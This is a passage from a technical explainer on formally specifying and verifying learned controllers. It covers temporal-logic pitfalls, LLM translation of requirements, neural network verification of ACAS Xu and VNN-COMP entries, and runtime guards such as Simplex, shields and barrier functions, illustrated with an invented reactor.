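or "always, if m is at least 107, then at every moment from 1 to 60 seconds later, r is at most 0". The English sentence contained no 60, so someone who knows the plant has to choose that number. A verifier can then confirm that the repaired formula implies the 110% limit, given that power rises by at most 2 points a second and that readings come every half second. The same check on the first version would have produced the stop-and-go run as a counterexample.

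A similar gap appears in the dressing robot's requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which turns structured English into temporal logic. They wrote that "upon" losing track of the user, the robot shall immediately stop. In FRET, "upon" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" to every moment it is true. The generated formula therefore requires the robot to be still at the moment it loses track of the user. Unless another requirement forbids it, the robot may move again one step later, while it still cannot track the person it is dressing. Ordinary English blurs this distinction. *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*, a set of slides by Katis (2022), raises the same question about the word "when" in a set of autopilot requirements from Lockheed Martin.

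Leaving out a time window is a more serious mistake. G (m ≥ 107 → F (r ≤ 0)) only requires power to stop rising eventually, which allows it to climb for an hour first. This makes the requirement a liveness property, so no finite record of the reactor can show a violation. The mistake is easy to make in FRET, which defaults to "eventually" when the user gives no timing (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025, *Adventures in FRET and Specification*). Four of the dressing robot's 117 distinct formal requirements have no timing.

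A formula can also hold because its trigger never occurs, which engineers call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the reactor model expresses power as a fraction, so that 107% is 1.07. The condition m ≥ 107 is then never true, so a verifier will pass the formula however the shutdown system behaves. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) cites a 1997 finding from IBM's laboratory in Haifa that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

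A simple test for this is to replace the part after the arrow with "false". If G (m ≥ 107 → false) also holds, readings never reach 107 in the model. For a protection system this may be good news, since a good controller should keep power well below the shutdown setting, but it gives the engineers no evidence about the shutdown itself. They need to check the shutdown against a model in which something pushes power up.

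Finally, two sensible requirements can conflict. In Katis's slides, one requirement is that an autopilot must change from its "transition" state to "standby" when the pilot is in control, and another is that it must change from "transition" to "nominal" when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. If all these conditions hold at once, the autopilot has to enter two states. The pair is consistent, because some runs satisfy both requirements, but it is not realisable, because no autopilot can satisfy both for every possible input.

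FRET can search for such conflicts. For the dressing robot, it found that one requirement required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while two others required it to use several kinds of input first. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but did not report whether it removed the conflict. Some of their other checks timed out, and the tool ignores probabilities when checking for conflicts. Contradictory assumptions in an environment model are more dangerous than contradictory requirements, because no run satisfies all the assumptions, so every formula holds vacuously.

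### How well people read and write formulas

Researchers often recommend temporal logic because people can supposedly read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that made such claims without testing them on anyone but their own authors. They then tested 62 people, some recruited from formal-methods research groups. Participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for one team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specifications shown as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

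Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Participants also tended to approve specifications, and when one allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. In a real system, this is the serious kind of mistake. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

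Participants had to read a specification and think through every plan it allowed. A model checker could have worked through the plans for them, because the rules of the game are easy to formalise. The result is more worrying for requirements with no formal definition of success, because a human reader is the last check on them.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) set smaller tasks in *Little Tricky Logic*. Their project began when two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a brief introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. When translating LTL formulas into English, students got 23 to 24% wrong and researchers 15%. When translating English into LTL, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%, though the researchers' figure is rough because they gave only 58 answers. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always".

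With FRET, engineers don't have to write formulas themselves. They fill in fields for when a requirement applies, what triggers it, which component is responsible, how soon it must respond and what must then be true. For the invented reactor, an engineer might write, "Whenever reading_at_least_107 the Reactor shall within 1 second satisfy power_not_rising." FRET would translate this sentence correctly, but the formula would have the stop-and-go fault because the sentence has it too. The tool also produces diagrams and simulations, which give the engineer another chance to notice the fault.

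Much of the benefit seems to come from the questions engineers have to answer as they fill in the fields. When Farrell and colleagues worked on an aircraft engine controller with Collins Aerospace, the company's 14 requirements grew to 42 through discussion and a study of its test cases. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the industrial partner valued the tool because it forced people to think about what the requirements meant. Chakraborty and colleagues needed about ten hours with their expert over ten weeks. The word "timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. However, FRET has no way to express "for every sensor", so Farrell and colleagues had to find a workaround.

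### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary English into formulas, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English and Walker (2025) found near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks tested only the logical structure. A usable formula must also tie each symbol to the right signal in the system. In *GinSign* (2025), which used settings such as traffic lights and a warehouse, a translator called NL2TL got the structure right in 95 to 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell to between 46 and 60% when the symbols also had to match the system. Reactor limits would add a further difficulty because they involve real-valued signals, physical units and numerical thresholds, which, according to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most work on translation leaves out.

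In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six general-purpose models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. On a first attempt, the best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time. All six models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

The hardest requirement was short, but the models got it right in only 17% of attempts. It allowed manual override except when either of two conditions held. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This looks plausible, but it is also true of a run in which override is permitted while a condition holds, which the requirement was meant to exclude. Forbidding that requires the reverse implication, "if override is permitted, neither condition holds".

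Comparing several models' translations of the same text can catch such errors. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses two models, each at two randomness settings, to produce four formulas. A program converts the formulas into automata, simple machines that accept or reject runs, and finds runs on which they disagree. A language model then judges whether the English text allows each run, and the translating models try again with that feedback. On two benchmarks from which the researchers had removed ambiguous items, 96.4% and 100% of the final formulas were correct.

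Saha and colleagues also tried the method on Virginia's driving code, whose sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the items in one of the benchmarks. Formulas from the four translators had the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark items but only 25% of the driving laws. After refinement, human reviewers checked 106 laws. For each law, they looked at one run that the final formula counted as a violation, and in 89 cases they agreed that the run broke the law. A single run can show that a formula is wrong, but agreement on one run is weak evidence that the rest of the formula is right. The translators may also all make the same mistake, in which case the program finds no disagreement and stops. The researchers accepted this risk because such shared mistakes were uncommon in their tests.

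### Why a checker cannot confirm the intention

A model checker takes only a model and a formula as input, so it can't tell whether the formula matches what the owners intended. Software can compare the formula with a second one, as it did with the stop-and-go fault, but that worked only because a correct formula for the 110% limit already existed. Software can also translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses this comparison to determine whether to withhold a translation. However, the two texts may match perfectly even if the original sentence was ambiguous or wrong.

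A person eventually has to judge whether a specification is right, and judging an example run is often easier than judging a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method for people who know what they want but cannot write temporal logic. The program shows them example runs, they label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates the candidate formulas that disagree with it. An owner who could not find the fault in F₀₋₁ (r ≤ 0) would probably reject a run in which power pauses for a tenth of a second and then climbs past 110%.

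This depends on the example runs including everything that matters. If they list only power and rod positions, a reviewer will approve a run in which the reactor shuts down on time and then loses its cooling water, as happened at Three Mile Island.

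## Checking a learned controller against the formula

To check a formula such as G (p ≤ 110), a verifier also needs a model of the controller and a model of the reactor it acts on. The model of a learned controller can be exact, because a trained network is a complete list of numbers and operations, but it is hard to reason about. Engineers write the reactor model themselves and can keep it simple, but it may not match the real reactor.

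### Modelling the surroundings

Suppose the invented reactor starts between 99 and 101% of rated power, and the engineers assume only that power rises by at most 2 percentage points a second. After 3 seconds, power is at most 101 + 2 × 3 = 107%. This bound is a sound overapproximation, since the real core would probably still be near 100%. After 4.5 seconds the bound reaches the 110% limit, so to prove that power stays within the limit for longer, the verifier has to account for the controller's actions.

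Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give a similar model of a car that must stop before an obstacle. The brakes slow the car at a rate B, but a disturbance can push it forward at up to D. From speed v, the car may need a distance of v²/(2(B − D)) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that manage 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres without a disturbance and about 33 metres with a disturbance of up to 2 metres per second squared. The proof covers every disturbance in the range, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that engineers can't safely ignore a disturbance with a 5% chance, because it might happen during a long drive. To allow for every disturbance, the car has to leave a bigger gap even when there is none.

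The assumed range may still be too narrow. Under the bound Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, if the model has a 0.0001 probability of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 10,000 steps (83 minutes for the invented reactor) gives only about 37% confidence. Engineers can make errors less likely by widening the model, for example by allowing rises of 3 points a second instead of 2. But this lowers the highest safe shutdown setting from 107% to 105.5%, which leaves the reactor less room to operate. The 0.0001 figure is also hard to verify, because the model's errors may be concentrated in conditions that nobody has observed yet.

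People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, so that no one has to predict what the person will do. If the set is very broad, however, there may be no controller that is safe for every behaviour in it. Researchers also disagree about how much of the open world any such model can cover.

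Developers could also train an environment model on data. Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models on a scale, with trained black-box simulators near the bottom and models verified against the laws of physics near the top. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that learned models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits that a safety argument depends on. For example, a model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility worsens during a journey.

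### Checking a small network by hand

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Suppose the invented reactor's controller has just two of these. Its input x is power minus 100, and its output y is the rate, in points per second, at which it moves power up:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
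y = h₁ − h₂

The engineers want to show that y is at most 1.5 whenever power is between 99 and 101%, so x is between −1 and 1. They can't test every value of x, but they can pass the whole interval through the network. Since 1 − x lies between 0 and 2, h₁ does too. Since −x lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on y is therefore 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property.

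In fact y never gets near 2. For that, h₁ would have to be 2, which happens only at x = −1, and h₂ would have to be 0, which happens only when x is at least 0. The interval calculation lost this connection between the two units. Splitting the problem into cases restores it:

- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 1 − x and h₂ = −x, so y = 1.
- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = 1 − x and h₂ = 0, so y = 1 − x, which is at most 1.

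The property therefore holds for every power level in the range. If the engineers had required y ≤ 0.9 instead, the same calculation would have produced a counterexample, such as 99.5% power, where y is 1.

Only h₂ needed a split, because 1 − x is never negative in this range. Avoiding splits is important in larger networks, where n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

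Their tool, also called Reluplex, searches for values of the inputs, units and outputs that obey all the network's equations but violate the property. If no such values exist, the property holds. The tool lets a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairs it, and it splits a unit into cases only after five repairs. Each split tightens the bounds on other units. On the aircraft networks described below, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

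The leading tools bound each unit's output with linear functions of its inputs instead of fixed intervals, which preserves some of the dependence between units. If these bounds are too loose to decide whether the controller satisfies the formula, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and check many of them at once on graphics processors.

### From the network to the reactor

The invented network never raises power by more than 1 point a second, but it can still let the reactor exceed 110%. Above 101%, both units are 0, so y is 0 and the controller neither raises nor lowers power. If changes in the cooling water can push power up by as much as 0.5 points a second, power could drift from 101% to 110% in 18 seconds without a separate shutdown system. The property y ≤ 1.5 is still true, but it covers only a single pass through the network. The owners' limit applies to the closed loop,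 in which the controller and the reactor repeatedly act on each other.

The engineers could repair the controller by removing the ReLU from h₁, so that the output is always 1 − x when power is above 100%. The controller then lowers power whenever it is above 101%. They can check the result by reachability analysis, which computes all the states the system could be in after each step. If power starts between 99% and 101% and the cooling water raises it as much as the model allows, the highest possible power at the next three half-second readings is 101.25%, 101.375% and about 101.44%. This maximum keeps approaching 101.5% but never exceeds it.

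This works only if the calculation tracks power and the controller's output together. A cruder calculation might pair the highest power with the largest output at every step, even though the controller never produces that output at high power. Its bound would grow by 0.75 points per reading, and it would report a false violation after 6.5 seconds.

Each of these calculations covers a fixed number of steps. A barrier certificate can cover a run of any length. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

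- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- No behaviour that the environment model allows takes the system from B ≤ 0 to B > 0.

No run can then reach an unsafe state. For the repaired reactor, B = power − 101.5 works. If a reading shows x between 0 and 1.5, power rises by at most (1 − x) + 0.5 points a second until the next reading, so the next x is at most 0.5x + 0.75, which is never more than 1.5. If a reading shows power below 100%, it can rise by at most 0.75 points before the next reading, so it also stays below 101.5%. The condition B ≤ 0 is therefore an invariant in the sense of Alpern and Schneider, applied to a physical system.

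Barrier certificates are much harder to find for systems with many interacting quantities. Fulton and Platzer point out that no algorithm can settle such questions for arbitrary controllers and differential equations, so people have to build the proofs with partial help from software. Another option is to train a second network as the certificate and then check that network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes problems of this kind, in which a tool must check the certificate over the whole range of states. The systems are small, with two to six state variables.

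The competition also includes a stability problem for a quadrotor drone. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, to make the problem easier to check. A proof would therefore apply to the approximation, and relying on it for a real drone would require a separate bound on the approximation's error.

### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

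Collision avoidance is a good test of these methods because it has a clear specification. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large airliners carry. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Its advice comes from a huge table of scores rather than a neural network, but it raises a similar difficulty because an optimisation program produced the table and nobody wrote down a reason for each entry.

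Part of this table has more than 38 million points, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, first worked out when each piece of advice would be safe, whatever the table recommended, instead of trying to verify the table directly. Suppose an intruder at the same height is approaching head-on at 1,000 feet a second, and a pilot in level flight immediately obeys an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity, it takes about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the instruction is safe if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away. The fuller model requires a much greater distance because it gives the pilot up to five seconds to react and assumes the worst about the aircraft's movements in the meantime.

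Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version of this result with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They compared these safe regions with the advice in the table. Some of the advice was provably safe, but in some situations following the table could lead to a near collision, and they reported these to the ACAS X developers. Because the safe regions don't depend on the table, the developers could reuse them to check later versions.

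The 2015 model by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues rejected any advice that would not remain safe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time. Their 2016 paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the safe regions to include advice that a later instruction can correct. This made the comparison with ACAS X more useful for instructions such as "do not climb" and revealed further unexpected behaviour.

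The proofs assume perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who follows the system's advice. But pilots may also receive instructions from air traffic controllers, and in 2002 a conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS's advice led to a collision over Überlingen, Germany. A proof that assumes pilots follow the system's advice would not have covered that collision.

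### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turning left or right. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks as a prototype replacement that needs less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns in each direction, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

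Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. The results for five of them show how much the difficulty varied:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
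| In certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The two kinds of violation had different explanations. The 35 networks gave "clear of conflict" the worst score because they tend to repeat their previous advice. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, so the property was too strict. The "weak left" violation was a real disagreement with the original table, and they expected retraining to correct it. Reluplex could find both violations, but people had to decide which was a fault.

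None of the ten properties mentions a collision. Each one constrains what a network does at a single moment, like y ≤ 1.5 in the invented reactor. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop to find out whether the aircraft would stay apart. It generously assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight.

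Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the networks once for each grid cell. For every group of near collisions, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the cells in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no cells were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. If these steps led back to that distance, two aircraft could start outside the system's range and still end up in a near collision.

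The search found such chains, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In one case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the unmanned aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back. In another, the networks changed their advice from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. The angle to the intruder had just passed from −180 to 180 degrees, so the input jumped although the aircraft had barely moved.

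Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower operating domain. If the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs avoids all near collisions at the one-second checks. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't apply to the original networks, although a developer could choose to fly the rounded version. When Bak and Tran tried slightly lower speeds, they found a near collision at 964 feet per second.

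Simulation would probably have missed that case. The developers had assessed the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with their altitudes converging. Each batch contained an average of 17 near collisions at the same altitude but only 0.07 with converging altitudes. None of the near collisions in the 150 million converging-altitude simulations involved an unmanned aircraft flying faster than 343 feet a second.

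Proving a property of a network is therefore not enough to prove that a flight is safe. Katz and colleagues had proved sensible properties of this same family of networks, but the outcome of a flight depends on a long sequence of advice, on switches between networks and on how the aircraft respond. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that ACAS Xu equipment in service is unsafe. It also doesn't show that the prototype would be worse than no system at all, because it might prevent many more collisions than it causes. A developer would have to specify and support that claim separately, in terms of probabilities.

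### What the tools can check in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. The annual VNN-COMP competition runs them on shared problems with strict time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 sets. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each ACAS Xu problem now has a limit of 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours for each network it verified against the first property in the table above.

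The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so writing a competitive verifier may no longer take years of specialist work. Vibecheck still relies on methods researchers developed over many years.

The networks in the competition vary widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tool must check |
|---|---|---|
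| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence stay in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | Slight changes to an image don't change its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label |

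The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A small network checked over a wide range of inputs can be harder than a huge one checked for changes to a single pixel, because the wide range can leave many units undecided between active and inactive, while the pixel change leaves most units undisturbed. When Katz and colleagues checked an ACAS Xu network around one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

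Most of the image problems concern local robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) defines a network f as locally robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. This property is popular because nobody has to define what a pedestrian or a cat looks like. However, it only compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that gives a pedestrian the same wrong label in every image within ε of x is locally robust at x.

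Even this modest property is hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for state-of-the-art image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. One classifier labels 84% of images correctly in a standard ten-class test, and a verifier could prove that the label stays correct for 66% of images when every pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stays correct under changes of that size for 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

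The verifiers can also produce wrong results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

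A proof may also be correct but apply to a slightly different program from the one that runs. Alberti and colleagues explain that most tools reason about exact real numbers, while computers round them. Developers also often rescale a network's inputs in separate code that the verifier doesn't check. In the invented reactor, a proof for x between −1 and 1 would be little use if that separate code expressed power as a fraction. At 110% power, x would be 0.1 instead of 10, and the controller would keep raising power.

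The environment model is a problem again when a controller uses camera images. In one competition problem, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. No formula describes every image the camera could take, so researchers placed an image-generating network in front of the controller. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the scene. A tool can then check all combinations of these four numbers, but the result covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include images with rain on the lens.

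### The distance to language models

These tools cannot come close to verifying frontier language models. Some models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. The vision transformers in the competition, which their designers simplified to make verification possible, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. A language model also takes its own output as input, so even a short reply involves many passes through the network, which makes verification a closed-loop problem.

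Current tools can cover only a small part of a language system, as the sentence filter in the table shows. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated variants of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists. The tool checks whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

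Verifying a trillion-parameter model would also require a formula that specifies what the model must never write, and local robustness is not a substitute for that formula.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that traditional verification will scale to modern networks and recommend statistical guarantees instead. Such a guarantee puts an upper bound on the probability that a system fails on its next use, given how often each kind of input occurs. They would analyse the whole system as well as the network, because a failure in the network does not always endanger the system. The statistical approach can handle much larger networks, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause failures.

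### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators do not generally require a proof about the closed loop before approving a learned component. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that asks for "learning assurance". Developers have to define the operating domain, show that their data represents it, control the training process, and provide evidence that the trained model is stable and works on new inputs. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach into detailed specifications.

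Formal methods can supply part of this evidence, and EASA studied how in a joint project with the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. Collins also contributed a realistic example to VNN-COMP, a set of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a tool must check that

- the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change somewhat;
- it moves in the right direction when readings shift steadily;
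- it falls within an expected range when the readings are in given ranges.

These are properties of the network alone. An airline would also want to know that mechanics will replace the part before it fails, which depends on the sensors, the maintenance schedule and the mechanics.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. EASA's guidance covers only the first kind. That restriction suits formal verification, because a proof about a network no longer applies once its parameters change.

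## Guarding an unchecked controller while it runs

A learned controller may be too large to verify, and a proof about it no longer applies after its developers retrain it. Engineers can avoid both problems by leaving the controller unchecked and placing a small guard between it and the machine. The guard receives each command together with the latest measurements, passes the command on if it is safe, and otherwise changes or replaces it. If the engineers can prove that the guard prevents violations whatever sequence of commands it receives, the proof holds for any controller.

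*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guard's proof gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that developers can change the controller without redoing the proof. The paper still calls for some independent confidence in the controller. The guard's proof depends on a model of the environment, and if the controller triggers the guard every few minutes, any error in that model has many chances to cause harm.

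A guard has to act before the system reaches its limit, just as a reactor's licence sets the shutdown point below the limit. If the example reactor is at 109% and power is rising by 2 points a second, power will pass 110% whatever the guard orders. The guard therefore has to keep the reactor within a smaller set of states than the limit allows, from which it can still prevent a violation.

### Three designs

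Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It consists of a monitor, a simple backup controller and a switch between the backup and the main controller. For the invented reactor, the backup is the shutdown, and the guard switches to it at the shutdown setting from earlier, 110 − 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 107%. The guard makes one comparison and gives one order, and the engineers can prove it correct without examining the controller's network. But it can only do nothing or shut the reactor down.

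A shield takes the command into account as well as the reading. It blocks any command after which a violation could no longer be prevented. Suppose each command sets how fast power rises until the next reading. Power may rise 2 more points after a shutdown is ordered at that reading, so the reading must be no higher than 108%. If power is at 107.4%, the shield blocks a command to raise it by 2 points a second, which would take it to 108.4%, but allows a command to raise it by 1 point a second, which would take it only to 107.9%. The reactor keeps running where Simplex would have shut it down, but the engineers need to know what each command does to power, while for Simplex they needed to know only the fastest possible rise.

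The third design, a control barrier function, limits how fast the system approaches the boundary. Let h be the remaining margin, 110 − p. The guard requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

which means that the margin may shrink only in proportion to its size. If γ is 0.5, power may rise by at most 0.5 × (110 − p) points a second. That is 2 points a second at 106%, so the guard changes nothing below that level. At 108% it permits 1 point a second, and at 109% half a point. With a reading every half second, the margin shrinks by at most a quarter between readings and never reaches zero. When the controller asks for more, the guard substitutes the closest command that the rule permits. A barrier certificate, as described in the previous section, covers one particular controller before it goes into operation, whereas this rule constrains any controller during operation.

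A larger γ gives the controller more freedom but requires harder braking near the limit. If γ were 3, the guard would allow power to rise at the full 2 points a second at 109.2%, and power would reach 110.2% by the next reading. The usual proof assumes that the guard acts continuously, so engineers must recheck the rule for their actual reading interval.

The table shows how each guard responds when the controller asks to raise power by 2 points a second.

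| Latest reading | Simplex | Shield | Barrier function (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 106.8% | Pass | Pass | Reduce to 1.6 points a second |
| 107.4% | Shut down | Block, but permit up to 1.2 points a second | Reduce to 1.3 points a second |
| 108% | Shut down | Block any rise | Reduce to 1 point a second |

The barrier function lets power climb above 108%, where a shutdown may come too late if the gentler method fails. The engineers could combine the two designs by basing the barrier function on 107% instead of 110%. Power would then approach 107% more and more slowly, and the shutdown would remain as a backup.

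### When the model is wrong

All these numbers depend on power rising by at most 2 points a second. Suppose it can rise by 3, and one reading is just below 107%, so the Simplex guard does nothing. Half a second later power is at about 108.5% and the guard orders a shutdown, but power reaches about 111.5% before the rise stops, even though the guard has worked exactly as the engineers proved it would. The shield fails in the same way, because a command expected to raise power from 107% to 108% raises it to 108.5%.

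Engineers can make the rule allow for a range of disturbances. If changes in the cooling water can raise power by up to half a point a second, the barrier function has to subtract that from the rate of increase it permits. The controller may then raise power by only half a point a second at 108%, and not at all at 109%.

The 107% setting also depends on the guard producing its result instantly, which is a reasonable assumption for a single comparison but not for a long calculation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, consider a monitor whose calculation takes up to one reading interval, ε. They prove that it will warn in time if it looks 2ε + h ahead, where h is now the time needed to stop. For the invented reactor, 2ε + h is 2 seconds, during which power can rise 4 points, so the switching point would fall to 106%.

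One monitor checks barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. It repeatedly checks such a function over the states the system could reach within the look-ahead time, rather than over every possible state in advance. This can greatly reduce computation. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points, while an equally fine grid along a single path needs only about 100. But engineers may discover that a barrier function is faulty only while the machine is running, so they need a fallback that doesn't depend on that function.

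### A guard that has saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft uses the same design to guard a human pilot instead of a learned controller. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

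Auto GCAS, used on the F-16, is a Simplex guard with one fixed backup manoeuvre. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre. Because the system makes this prediction in flight, its designers did not have to work out in advance which combinations of speed, angle and landscape are safe.

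The designers ranked its three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions is the lowest priority of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system. More detailed requirements, which Hobbs and colleagues summarise, forbid the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. An aircraft with failed navigation equipment could therefore hit a mountain without Auto GCAS violating its specification.

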